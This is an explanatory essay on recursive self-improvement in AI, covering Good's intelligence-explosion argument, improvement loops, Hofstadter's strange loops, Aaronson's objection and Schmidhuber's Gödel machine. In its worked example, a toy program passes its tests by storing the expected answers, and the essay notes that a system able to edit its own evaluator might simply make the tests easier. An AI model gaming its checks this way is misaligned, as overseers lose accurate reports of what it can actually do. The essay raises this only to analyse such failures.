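# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what it would require, and how a system could tell that it has improved

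## What recursive self-improvement is, and the parts it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system changes itself and the changes it keeps make it better at improving itself further. A chess program that plays a little better after every thousand practice games is improving, but it improves recursively only if it also finds better ways to practise, so that a thousand games bring a larger gain than they would have under the old method. The idea matters for forecasts about AI because such a process could speed itself up, though it could also slow down if each gain made the next one harder to find.

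*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might pass from human-level to far greater ability, uses "self" to mean that the process acts on itself, which implies nothing about whether the AI has a mind. Companies differ on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some leading AI companies include any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, as ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports, while others reserve the term for AI that does the work with full autonomy. But full autonomy isn't necessary for recursion, since a team of people and AI agents can keep getting better at improving AI. It isn't sufficient either, because a fully autonomous system can repeat one procedure forever without getting any better at it.

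An older and more useful definition counts self-improvement as recursive when it expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2007. The argument that made people take the prospect seriously predates those writings.

### Good's argument, and what it assumes about "better"

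The statistician Irving John Good sketched it in a 1959 report on automata: once a machine is good enough, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that people still quote. With one missing step filled in, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human being in all intellectual activities.
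2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It can beat anything people can design, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine is in the same position, the steps repeat, and an "intelligence explosion" follows.

Step 4 comes from *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), in which the philosopher restates the argument as strict premises to see which one an opponent should attack. He settles on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The conclusion depends heavily on this thesis. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 49 successions the newest machine is more than a hundred times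 as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also describes a series in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains never stop, but they total only about 21%, so there is no explosion. Good's steps are compatible with either series. Chalmers adds that intelligence might correlate poorly with design ability, in which case step 3 would need more than a definition to support it.

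The argument also assumes that machines can be ranked from worse to better on a single scale. *Against the singularity hypothesis* requires any such hypothesis to name the quantity that will grow, and takes that quantity to be general intelligence. Chalmers points out that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one, so the measure has to match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

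He avoids the problem by replacing intelligence with some capacity G, such as programming ability, where more of G brings at least proportionately more ability to build systems with G. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will grow from generation to generation unless something intervenes. Any other capacity that people care about will grow too if it correlates with G. I think most readers would grant that this version is stronger, but it replaces one large assumption with several smaller ones that need checking.

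Good and Chalmers both assume that one machine can be better than another, but neither argument includes a step in which anyone finds out whether it is. An engineer, whether a person or a program, still has to determine whether a new design is better than the old one, and can get the answer wrong. This may be easy for software with a single job. For general-purpose software, Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, argued that every change improves performance in some areas and worsens it in others, and asked how anyone would rank two systems if one is better at chess and the other at poker.

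### Four things that can change

Much of the confusion about self-improving AI comes from using one word for changes to quite different objects.

The smallest thing a system can improve is a single answer. A language model can draft a reply, criticise the draft and write a better one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of extra computation at the time of use from learning that changes the model's state. The extra computation typically leaves no lasting change, so the model starts the next question from the same state as before.

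A change to the task system lasts, so later tasks benefit from it. The task system is whatever does the work. In a present-day AI agent, it consists of a model and a "harness", which is the prompts, tools, stored memories and code that let the model act. Training can alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and an edit to the harness can give the agent a new tool or better instructions.

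The system also needs an improver, the part or procedure that proposes changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses the example of a robot learning to grasp to distinguish a capability from the process that improves it. If the robot learns to pick up cups, its task system has improved. Its improver has also improved if its learning procedure changes so that it masters bottles in fifty attempts, when the old procedure would have needed five hundred.

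The evaluator is whatever judges a change, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a person, or another model. A new evaluator may be better at catching faults, or it may only be more lenient. Either way, scores from before and after the switch don't measure the same thing.

Only a better improver makes the process recursive. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

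Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the object under change, Φ is the feedback, I is the improver and k counts the rounds. If I stays the same for every k, then the hundredth version comes out of the same procedure as the first. The versions may get stronger and stronger, and the ability to produce stronger versions has still not moved. Recursion requires that a changed I go to work in later rounds and do better there than the old one would have done.

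In practice the objects can overlap. When the task is programming and the improver works by writing code, the same model may both do the task and act as the improver, so training it to program better could also make it better at editing itself. Whether it does depends on Chalmers's correlation, because skill at fixing other people's bugs may not carry over to redesigning an AI agent.

Yampolskiy's 2015 classification distinguished self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Self-modification changes a program's code without making it better, as computer viruses do to escape detection. Self-improvement tunes a program but leaves its basic algorithm alone. In recursive self-improvement, a system "gets better at getting better". Inventing a faster kind of memory counted, but buying more memory did not. He called recursive self-improvement a purely theoretical concept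 with no known working example.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them posted in 2026. It sorts them by what improves and by how far people still check the results. Its main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Nearly all of the papers are about bounded self-refinement. The count is limited because the sample favours recent work and omits unpublished work at AI companies, and because a single annotator checked the sorting.

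A smaller tally in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Of 45 systems, 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key, and the improver is almost always a fixed program.

However, the line that Chen and colleagues draw conflates whether a system is recursive with whether it has an anchor. A system that rewrites its own improver while an unchanging test suite judges the results is recursive and has an anchor. Other papers draw the line elsewhere. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) counts a retrained evaluator as a recursive change if its scores guide later updates, whereas *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reserves its highest grade for an improver that improves itself. Claims that a system "is recursive" are therefore hard to compare without knowing which part of the system changed.

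### One loop, step by step

Whatever the object, the process has the same anatomy. One round consists of five parts:

1. There is a current version of the system.
2. The improver proposes a change, which yields a candidate version.
3. The evaluator examines the candidate and produces a feedback signal, often a score.
4. An acceptance rule turns the signal into a decision to keep or discard.
5. The retained version becomes the current version of the next round.

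Suppose a small program converts written dates into a standard format, and ten tests check its output. The first version passes four of them. The program also contains an improver, a routine that rewrites a randomly chosen line of the program's source code, which may be one of the routine's own lines. The acceptance rule keeps an edited version only if it passes more tests than the current one.

| Round | Proposed change | Tests passed, before and after | Decision |
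|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise the names of months | 4, then 6 | Keep |
| 2 | Read every all-number date as day first | 6, then 5 | Discard |
| 3 | Make the edit routine read the error message of a failing test before it picks a line | 6, then 6 | Discard |
| 4 | Store the expected answers to the four failing tests and look them up | 6, then 10 | Keep |

The first two rounds go as hoped. In round 3 the program finds a much better way of editing itself, but the loop discards it because the new routine converts no dates and so cannot raise the score in that round. The routine would help only in later rounds, by producing better proposals. A rule that kept any change that did not lower the score would have saved it, but would also have kept every useless change that did no harm.

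Round 4 is worse. The program now passes all ten tests but is no better at handling dates. An audit, an assessment on tasks that played no part in choosing the changes, would reveal this. On ten new dates of the same kinds, the final program would do about as well as the version from round 1. The loop has therefore discarded its only recursive change and kept a worthless one, even though it followed its rule correctly each time.

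### Two senses of "gradient"

People often describe the signal in such a loop as a gradient to follow. "Gradient" has an exact meaning in machine learning and is used more loosely elsewhere.

Strictly, a gradient is a derivative or a list of derivatives. Engineers train a neural network by choosing a loss, a formula that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and computing how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight. For example, if a network has a single weight w and the loss is (w − 3)², then at w = 1 the loss is 4 and the derivative is −4, so a small increase in w will lower the loss. The training procedure multiplies the derivative by a step size and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. A large network has billions of weights, and one pass of calculation gives the derivatives for all of them without trying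 any changes.

The looser sense is the difference in score before and after a change. The date program scored 4 and then 6, a difference of +2. This difference can be calculated only after the candidate has run, and it applies only to that one change, so it doesn't show what to try next. Program code has no derivative to use instead, because there is usually nothing halfway between one line of code and another.

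Evolution works with differences of this kind. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a "fitness gradient" along which primates happened to evolve, and notes that evolution has no foresight, so it builds something complex only if each addition is immediately useful. A human designer can make several changes together, even if each would do damage alone. An improver that follows a before-and-after gradient one edit at a time is limited in the same way as evolution. In the date program, changing the format in which one function passes dates to another would break the tests until the second function changed too, so the loop would discard either change made alone.

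Ordinary training is not yet recursive self-improvement in the exact sense, even though it changes a system millions of times. Each step changes the weights, but the loss (the loop's evaluator) and the rule that turns derivatives into new weights (its improver) stay as the engineers wrote them. Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky calls an arrangement in which one component optimises another "non-recursive optimization".

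Training can still be part of a recursive process if the trained model then changes how training works, for example by selecting the data or rewriting the training code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used each generation of models to help write the code behind the next. The process therefore need not take place inside one program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, which people, AI agents and automated tests can carry out together. The paper also cautions that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that a sustained process of this kind exists.

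### What the process needs

A system first needs the ability to change itself, which requires understanding how it works as well as write access to its own files. Yampolskiy raised the possibility that any system complex enough to improve itself is too complex to understand itself, much as a squirrel cannot work out how a squirrel's brain operates. The problem might get worse as the system grew, if understanding a larger system took disproportionately more intelligence. He also asked whether some parts, such as the goals or the module that verifies new versions, would have to be protected from change, which would limit what the system could fix.

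Recursive self-improvement needs a signal that separates better versions of a system from worse ones. The signal could come from a mathematical proof, a record of reward, test scores, or the system's own judgment. These differ greatly in what they cover and how far anyone can trust them. Chen and colleagues find that training on self-generated material works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't. This complicates Good's argument, because it isn't clear that a design for a better mind can be checked in the same way.

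The signal also has to withstand gaming. Trial and error, under a rule that rewarded passing tests, was enough to produce the stored answers in round 4. A more capable improver would search harder and find more such shortcuts. If the system can also edit its evaluator, the simplest way to raise its score may be to make the test easier.

Finally, the returns must not diminish from round to round. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. If a compiler built to make other programs faster is applied to its own source code, the first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more no gains would remain. Yampolskiy includes undiminished returns in his description of a true recursive self-improver, but it is clearer to treat the two separately, because an improver can get better in every round while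 the gains shrink. Compounding, where gains in the improver grow from round to round, is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

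## Hofstadter's account: programs that improve programs

Good arrived at self-improving machines by asking what a very capable machine could design. Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, started by asking how a machine that only follows rules could be intelligent. His book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) draws on the logician Kurt Gödel, the artist M. C. Escher and the composer J. S. Bach to explain how a mind could arise from parts that have no mind. Chapter V, on recursion, ends with a proposal that programs should act on other programs and improve them. Hofstadter gives the proposal only a few sentences, but a good deal in other chapters bears on whether it could work.

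### From recursion to tangled recursion

A recursive procedure solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of the same problem. For example, the factorial of 4, written 4!, is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can compute it with two rules: the factorial of 1 is 1, and the factorial of any larger number n is n times the factorial of n − 1. To find 4!, the program calls itself to find 3!, then 2!, then 1!. The first rule gives 1! = 1, and the program then uses the second rule to compute 2! = 2, 3! = 6 and 4! = 24. Hofstadter stresses that a proper recursive definition isn't circular, because each call handles a simpler case and the calls eventually reach one that needs no further call.

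Hofstadter's chess example is a recursive procedure that depends on a simple judgment of positions. The program's best move is the one that leaves the opponent worst off. To find out how badly off the opponent is, the program calls the same procedure from the opponent's side, which calls it again from the program's side, and the calls continue to alternate. A counter drops by one with each call. When it reaches zero, the program stops looking ahead and scores the position with a simple formula that counts such things as the pieces on each side. Without that formula, the calls would have no scores to return.

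Neither program changes while it runs, so this is recursion in the ordinary programmer's sense and has nothing yet to do with self-improvement. What interests Hofstadter is that fixed rules of this kind can give results that nobody would foresee. He defines a sequence of numbers, Q, that starts with 1 and 1 and continues by the rule

Q(n) = Q(n − Q(n−1)) + Q(n − Q(n−2))

Each new value is the sum of two earlier values, and the two latest values determine how far back to count to find them. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 8, 8, 8, 10, 9, 10. Since the last two values listed are 9 and 10, the eighteenth is the sum of the values nine and ten places before it, 6 and 5, which is 11. The rule fits on one line, but the values repeat, jump and sometimes fall, and they seem to become more erratic as the sequence continues.

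From here Hofstadter moves quickly to intelligence. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Fixed recursive rules can produce unpredictable results.
2. A complicated enough recursive system might therefore break out of any pattern set in advance.
3. Breaking out of set patterns is one of the defining properties of intelligence.
4. A program that can change programs, including itself, has more ways to break out than one that merely calls itself.
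5. So programs that extend, improve, generalise and fix programs are a promising route to intelligence.

Hofstadter doesn't state step 4. He asks why programmers shouldn't go further and invent programs that modify themselves. He then suggests that this "tangled recursion" probably lies "at the heart of intelligence".

The argument is suggestive, but it has two gaps. The first is that unpredictability alone doesn't make a program intelligent. A program that picks its chess moves at random follows no pattern, but it plays badly. Intelligence requires leaving a pattern when it has stopped working, and replacing it with something that works better. The second gap is that the Q sequence produces its surprises from a rule that never changes, which undercuts the claim that a program needs to modify itself.

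### Rules that change rules

Hofstadter gives a better reason in the book's Introduction. An intelligent creature meets such an enormous variety of situations that no single list of rules could cover them. Plain rules are enough for routine situations. Mixtures of routine situations require rules for choosing which plain rule to apply, and situations that fit no known category require rules for inventing new rules.

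The program that converts dates could use all of these. With a plain rule, it might read 03/04/2025 as the third of April. A rule about rules would switch it to the fourth of March when the document comes from the United States. If a document uses a calendar that none of the existing rules cover, choosing among them won't help, and the program needs some way to write a new rule.

Hofstadter calls a rule that modifies plain rules a "metarule". In an improvement loop, plain rules belong to the task system and metarules to the improver. But if metarules improve the rules, something must improve the metarules, and something else must improve that. Hofstadter avoids this regress with the strange loop, his name for what happens when someone moves up or down through the levels of a system and unexpectedly ends up back at the start. A rule that can change rules, including itself, does not need an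 endless series of higher rules to improve it. He writes that loops of this kind are "without doubt" at the core of intelligence, which is much more confident than the "probably" of Chapter V.

The Introduction makes a stronger case than the Q sequence does because it ties self-modification to something useful, coping with situations the programmer didn't anticipate. It still doesn't prove that the rules must change. A program with a large enough set of fixed rules might learn to handle new situations by storing what it learns as data, which no one would call changing its rules. Near the end of the book, Hofstadter discusses what counts as a rule and what counts as data.

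### The level that stays fixed

Chapter XX describes a variant of chess in which a player may use a turn to change a rule. An ordinary knight moves two squares in one direction and one square to the side. In one version, a player could raise or lower either number by one, so that the knight moves three squares and one, for example. The game would be pointless if players could change the rules any way they liked, so there have to be rules for changing rules. Hofstadter imagines putting these on a second chessboard, where the position of the pieces encodes the rules for the first board. A third board encodes the rules for changing the second, and so on. The players can change every board except the top one, because no board above it has the rules for changing it.

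He then collapses all the boards into one. The same arrangement of pieces is now both the position in the game and the set of rules for moving, so every move changes the rules. There is no longer a top board, but no move can alter the players' shared conventions for reading the pieces as rules, or the fact that they take turns. Hofstadter calls what stays fixed the inviolate level and distinguishes it from the tangled level, where moves and rules change each other. The players could make the conventions changeable too, but they would then have to agree on how a position changes a convention, and that agreement would be a new inviolate level.

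The programming language LISP gives a more practical case. LISP has long been popular in AI research, partly because its programs, like its data, are lists. The list (+ 2 3) is an instruction to add 2 and 3. A LISP program can take this list, replace the plus sign with a multiplication sign and run the result, which gives 6 instead of 5. If the list is part of the program's own code, the program has rewritten itself.

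But a LISP program usually runs through an interpreter, another program that reads the code and carries it out. Hofstadter points out that at the interpreter's level, the interpreter is the only program running, and the "self-modifying program" is data that has changed. The interpreter handles plus signs and multiplication signs exactly as it did before. Both descriptions are correct, and which one seems natural depends on the level at which the observer views the system.

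The program has still changed, since it computes something different and might now do so much better. A fixed lower level allows a great deal of flexibility above it. Hofstadter compares this with human thought, in which people change their mental rules, and the rules for changing those rules, while their neurons go on working in the same way.

He uses the same idea against Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning who argued that a machine has no will of its own because its aims come from its programmer. On this view, a machine could have its own aims only if it programmed itself from nothing, which is absurd. Hofstadter replies that people didn't program themselves from nothing either, since their desires come from the organisation of a brain they didn't design. By the same reasoning, a system can improve itself without having written its first version or being able to change every part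 of its current one.

The fixed level limits which improvements a program can make. A LISP program can replace its slow sorting method with a fast one, but it can't make the interpreter run faster by rearranging its own lists. If it can also edit the interpreter's file, the fixed level moves down to the processor. Today's AI agents have similar layers. An agent that edits its own prompts and tools doesn't change the model's weights, and a process that retrains the weights usually doesn't change the training code.

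### What would make a change an improvement

Hofstadter wants programs that can extend, generalise, improve and fix programs. Extending or generalising a program means changing it, but improving or fixing it also requires a standard for what the program ought to do, which Chapter V does not provide.

"Typogenetics", another of the book's inventions, is a puzzle loosely modelled on DNA. Strings of letters encode operations, such as cutting, copying and deleting, that act on strings of letters. A string can thus produce operations that rewrite it, and the rewritten string then produces different operations. This is a very pure form of tangled recursion. But the rules don't make any string better than another, so a string can rewrite itself indefinitely without improving.

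The book's more practical examples do have standards, all supplied by people. Chapter X explains how programmers "bootstrap" a compiler. They write a small compiler, use it to translate a larger one, and use that to translate one larger still. Using programs to extend programs works here because the programmers know what the finished compiler must do and can check whether it does it.

Samuel's own draughts program, which Hofstadter describes in Chapter XVIII, comes closest to a program that improves itself. It could score a position with a quick formula that had adjustable weights, or by looking several moves ahead and applying the formula to the positions it found there. Suppose the formula gives the present position a score of 1, but looking ahead gives it 3. The program chose its move by looking ahead, then adjusted the weights slightly to bring the formula's score closer to 3. Better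 weights also improved the next look-ahead, since it used the same formula. Hofstadter notes this recursive effect, in which each way of scoring benefits from improvements in the other.

The gap between a quick judgment and a more careful one provides a signal, but a seriously flawed one. If the formula scored every position as zero, looking ahead would also give zero and the gap would vanish, but the program would have no basis for choosing moves. Samuel guarded against this by giving the difference in pieces a large weight that the program couldn't change. The method of adjusting the weights also stayed as he had written it, so the program got better at draughts but not at improving itself.

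Samuel's fixed weight suggests that the inviolate level could supply part of an answer by holding the system's standard of improvement. If a system is free to change everything else, that standard is safest where the system can't change it. Hofstadter gives a political example of what happens otherwise. As he tells it, President Nixon threatened during the Watergate scandal to obey only a "definitive" ruling of the Supreme Court, then claimed the right to decide what was definitive. If he had carried out the threat, he could have dismissed every ruling against him as not definitive. Hofstadter thought that the general reaction of society would then have had to settle the matter, since no higher court existed.

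However, Hofstadter's argument establishes only that something has to stay fixed while a system changes. The fixed level may contain no standard for judging the changes, or it may contain a bad one. A LISP interpreter never changes, but it runs harmful and useful edits in the same way. The conventions of the chess variant determine which moves are legal, but not which are good. The date program could not change its ten tests, but it could still pass them by storing the answers.

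### Judging reasoning by the same reasoning

A system that judged its own changes without an outside standard would face a problem like one Hofstadter raises about people in Chapter XX, where he asks how they could find out whether they are sane. Insane people often reason consistently, in their own peculiar way. Anyone who wonders whether their own logic is peculiar has to use that logic to find out, and Hofstadter writes that he sees no answer.

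This reminds Hofstadter of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed that no consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent one can, because by the usual rules of logic anything follows from a contradiction. So if such a system proves its own consistency, that is evidence that it is inconsistent. Hofstadter warns that applying the theorem to people is only a metaphor. The theorem applies more literally to programs that reason by formal proof, such as the Gödel machine, a later design for a self-rewriting program.

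The practical difficulty doesn't depend on the theorem. Suppose the date program writes its own tests and wrongly treats all-number dates as always putting the day first. It will make the same error in the answer key, and then pass every test. More tests of the same kind won't help, because both errors have the same source. Self-checking works better when the check uses different and simpler reasoning. Factoring 8,633 into 89 × 97 may take a program many steps, but it can confirm the result with one multiplication, which a mistake in its factoring method won't affect.

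A system might also lack a full view of what it is judging. Hofstadter imagines a program with a symbol for itself that influences its decisions. The program has some idea of why it acts as it does, but it can't follow all of its own processes, so it can't trace a decision exactly to its source. If such a program tried to improve itself, it would be editing something it only partly understood. Hofstadter doesn't think this rules out useful self-understanding. People can understand how car engines work in general without knowing every detail of one engine, and he sees no reason in Gödel's work why they couldn't understand brains in the same way. This is a fair reply to Yampolskiy's squirrel, since a system may need only a general understanding of its design to find a better one, though it would still need to test whether the new design worked.

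Hofstadter doubted that anyone would ever write down a complete standard for good reasoning. He thought that deciding what is true is partly an art that relies on a sense of beauty and simplicity as well as logic. He expected an AI to face the same problem even if it surpassed human intelligence, and he was also unsure whether the idea of a "superintelligent" program made sense. This creates a tension in his account, because he wanted programs that improve programs but didn't believe in a formula for "better" that would cover everything such programs might do.

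### Aaronson's objection

In 1979 nobody could check whether intelligence needed tangled recursion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (September 2026) that we now know the answer. Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, including Aaronson, came to believe that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence. AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are "well-defined enough to judge", and nobody had to build self-reference into them at any stage. He looks for it in the neural networks, the chips and the training process and finds none.

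Aaronson argues that language models learned to talk about themselves from the same training on text that enabled them to talk about Pokémon and plate tectonics. He compares this with a computer, which can run a program that takes its own code as input. No engineer had to add a feature for this, because a machine that can run any program can run that one too. He thinks the old ideas that turned out to be right were about prediction and compression, where a system that predicts text well has found a short description of the text's regularities.

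Aaronson sets aside two possible exceptions. Developers often give a model instructions about its role and identity, but he thinks it would be intelligent without them. A language model also produces text in small pieces, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. He regards this as ordinary feedback, like that in many physical systems. Hofstadter's distinction between levels mostly supports him, because the text changes while the weights that process it stay the same. The case is less clear when a model writes itself a plan, follows it for a while and then revises it. The text then contains rules that the model is changing, much as a LISP program changes its lists while the interpreter stays fixed.

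This is a strong objection to the claim that engineers must design self-reference into an intelligent machine. In Chapter V, Hofstadter invites programmers to invent self-modifying programs, but the systems that succeeded were developed in other ways.

### Three replies

Aaronson concedes that a follower of Hofstadter could say self-reference might have emerged in language models without anyone building it, since the book never claimed that strange loops had to be engineered. But he doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up with the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. Chapter XX supports the follower's reading. In it, Hofstadter presents the loops behind ideas, consciousness and free will as emergent, with high-level patterns influencing the low-level activity that produces them.

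Evidence of a strange loop is hard to find. Alexis Hunt, a reader who replied to Aaronson, described a model that slipped a Russian word into a conversation in English and French. When asked why, the model answered that multilingual models sometimes do this when words in different languages have similar meanings. That may well be true, but the model could have learned it from text about language models without examining itself. Hunt made the same point about people who explain a mistake as a Freudian slip. To show that a strange loop had emerged, someone would have to find that a model represents its own processing and that this representation affects what it does, because fluent talk about itself isn't enough evidence.

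Another reader objected that Hofstadter had used self-reference to explain consciousness and never intelligence. Hofstadter's preface to the twentieth-anniversary edition partly supports this. In it, he complained that people had misunderstood what the book was about, and described it as an attempt to explain how a self can come out of matter that has none. Aaronson allows that Hofstadter could be right about consciousness. But the objection fails for the Introduction and Chapter V, which are explicitly about intelligence and which Aaronson did not misread.

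The most important reply for self-improvement is that Aaronson's evidence shows only that people could build highly capable systems without self-reference. Those people chose the network designs, collected the data, wrote the training code and decided which models to keep. Their success doesn't show what a system would need to take over that work. Hunt also observed that companies already use models to supervise the training of other models, which puts a limited form of self-reference back into the process. Whether such evaluators should change along with the systems they judge is a separate problem.

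Aaronson's comparison with the computer even supports Hofstadter's account. If a model can edit programs in general, it can edit the program that runs it, for the same reason that a computer can run a program on its own code. Tangled recursion might then result from general programming ability, without special design. But being able to edit programs doesn't guarantee that the model can tell whether an edit was good.

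Aaronson notes that the most famous uses of self-reference in mathematics and computer science were negative, and one of those results limits what any evaluator could do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose an exam has two questions and no time limit. The current system answers the first question correctly and stops. A candidate answers the first correctly, then runs some other program P, and answers the second correctly only once P has finished. The candidate wins 2 to 1 if P finishes and ties if P runs forever. An evaluator that could always tell whether the candidate was better could therefore also tell whether any program P finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

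So no evaluator can correctly compare every possible pair of programs. A time limit avoids the problem, since the evaluator can stop both systems after an hour and count the correct answers, but this only shows which system does better on that exam within an hour. The impossibility result therefore rules out a universal signal but still allows many useful ones. Aaronson's own claim about AI covers only tasks defined well enough to judge, which are the tasks where such signals are easiest to find.

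### Hofstadter's later views

Hofstadter had already misjudged at least once what intelligent behaviour requires. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about something else. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Language models shook him much more. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) reproduces parts of a podcast interview in which he describes the collapse of some of his core beliefs. He had always thought human-level AI possible in principle, but had expected it to take hundreds of years. Now he thought machines might soon be far more intelligent than people, and said this terrified and depressed him. He had been expressing similar fears in private since at least 2014, so the change was less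 sudden than it looked.

At each step, a language model passes signals through its network in one direction, from input to output, without looping back. Hofstadter said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network, and called himself naive. Some readers of the interview replied that the model does loop, because it keeps rereading its own output, and one compared this to a person writing down thoughts and then reading them over. Others thought that very little information passes through that loop compared with the amount that passes within the network. The loop is much simpler than the ones Hofstadter had in mind. He also no longer seemed sure that the human mind was as complex as he had believed when he wrote the book.

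Hofstadter kept his theory of strange loops. In an email interview with the science journalist John Horgan (2025), *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, he maintained that his 2007 book *I Am a Strange Loop* explains what consciousness and the "I" are, which is the part of his theory that Aaronson leaves open. By 2023, Hofstadter was wondering whether systems such as GPT-4 should be considered at least partly an "I".

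Horgan also asked Hofstadter whether he took seriously the idea of an approaching intelligence explosion. Hofstadter said it was "very possible", but he couldn't give a time frame. In about 1993 he had written an essay on whether humanity's machine successors would count as "us", with the year 2493 in its title. He later changed the year to 2093, and told Horgan he was considering 2033. He didn't explain how the explosion would happen or what would guide it. His fear came from the speed of AI's progress and what seemed to him its unstoppable momentum.

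## Proof as the signal: the Gödel machine

Hofstadter wanted programs that improve programs, but he never settled how such a program would tell an improvement from any other change. One answer is to require a proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. It makes a rewrite once it has proved that switching to the new version now will bring more expected reward than continuing to search. The design is mathematical, and Schmidhuber leaves open how to build a practical version.

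### Axioms, utility, searcher and switch

The machine starts with a problem solver, which interacts with the outside world by any ordinary method, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it. The searcher looks for a program, *switchprog*, and a proof that running it would be beneficial. In an improvement loop, the searcher is the improver and a simple proof checker is the evaluator. The feedback signal has only two values, proved or not yet proved. It arrives before the machine makes the change, so the machine can't guide its search by comparing performance before and after.

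Proofs start from axioms, which are statements that the searcher may use without proving them. The designers have to supply axioms about:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the initial software, including the proof searcher
- the environment, usually as a set of probabilities for how it will respond
- the rewards, and the costs of acting and computing
- the utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise
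- ordinary arithmetic and probability

It may seem circular for a program to contain a full description of itself, but programs that print their own code already do this.

A typical utility function is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here s is the complete state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r(t) is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. E is the expected value given s and Env.

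The searcher can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of logic to earlier lines. The instructions allow only valid steps, so checking a proof is easy. Another instruction reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the proof as a fact, which lets the machine reason from what it has observed as well as from its axioms.

### The theorem the machine must prove

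The machine has a single bit, *switchbit*, that starts at 0. Before setting it to 1 and handing control to *switchprog*, the machine must prove this "target theorem" for some time t₁ in the near future:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

In words, expected utility is higher if the machine switches at t₁ than if it doesn't. If the bit stays at 0, the searcher carries on and may find a better switch later, so the right-hand side includes the value of every later switch it might make.

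Schmidhuber's optimality result follows almost at once. If the axioms are consistent, every switch the machine makes is "globally optimal" for any utility function the designers can write down formally. By this he means that switching has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

The phrase means less than it seems to, because the comparison covers only the alternatives that this particular searcher would reach, valued by these axioms and this utility function. The result doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Requiring the axioms to be consistent is also not enough, since consistent axioms can be false. For example, if a hardware axiom understates how long an instruction takes, the machine may validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

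Still, this acceptance rule avoids the mistake that the date program made in round 3, when it discarded a better way of editing itself. The Gödel machine's utility covers the whole future, so a change that helps only through later changes can be accepted. The machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better as measured by the old one. It therefore can't adopt a bogus function just because that function would give it large rewards.

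### A rewrite with a proof, and one without

Suppose the date program is now a Gödel machine with 1,600,000 steps left, and it earns one unit of reward for each date it converts. Every date has eight characters, and reading a character takes one step. The current routine reads each date twice, so it needs 16 steps per date. The candidate reads each date once, needs 8 steps, and deletes the proof searcher because nothing will be left to improve. According to the axioms, no routine can convert a date without reading all of it, and installing any new routine takes at least 800 steps, during which the machine converts no dates. Installing the candidate takes exactly 800. Proof search runs on a separate processor, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

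If the machine switches now, it will convert (1,600,000 − 800) / 8 = 199,900 dates. If it never switches, it will convert 100,000. It also has to rule out waiting for something better. Suppose it waits w steps and then installs the fastest routine possible. It converts at most

w/16 + (1,600,000 − w − 800)/8 = 199,900 − w/16

dates, which is below 199,900 for every w above zero. That proves the target theorem, and the machine switches.

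The machine often has to prove only which utility is larger, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. If the machine runs for a long time, the time saved will easily exceed the short time needed to install the rewrite.

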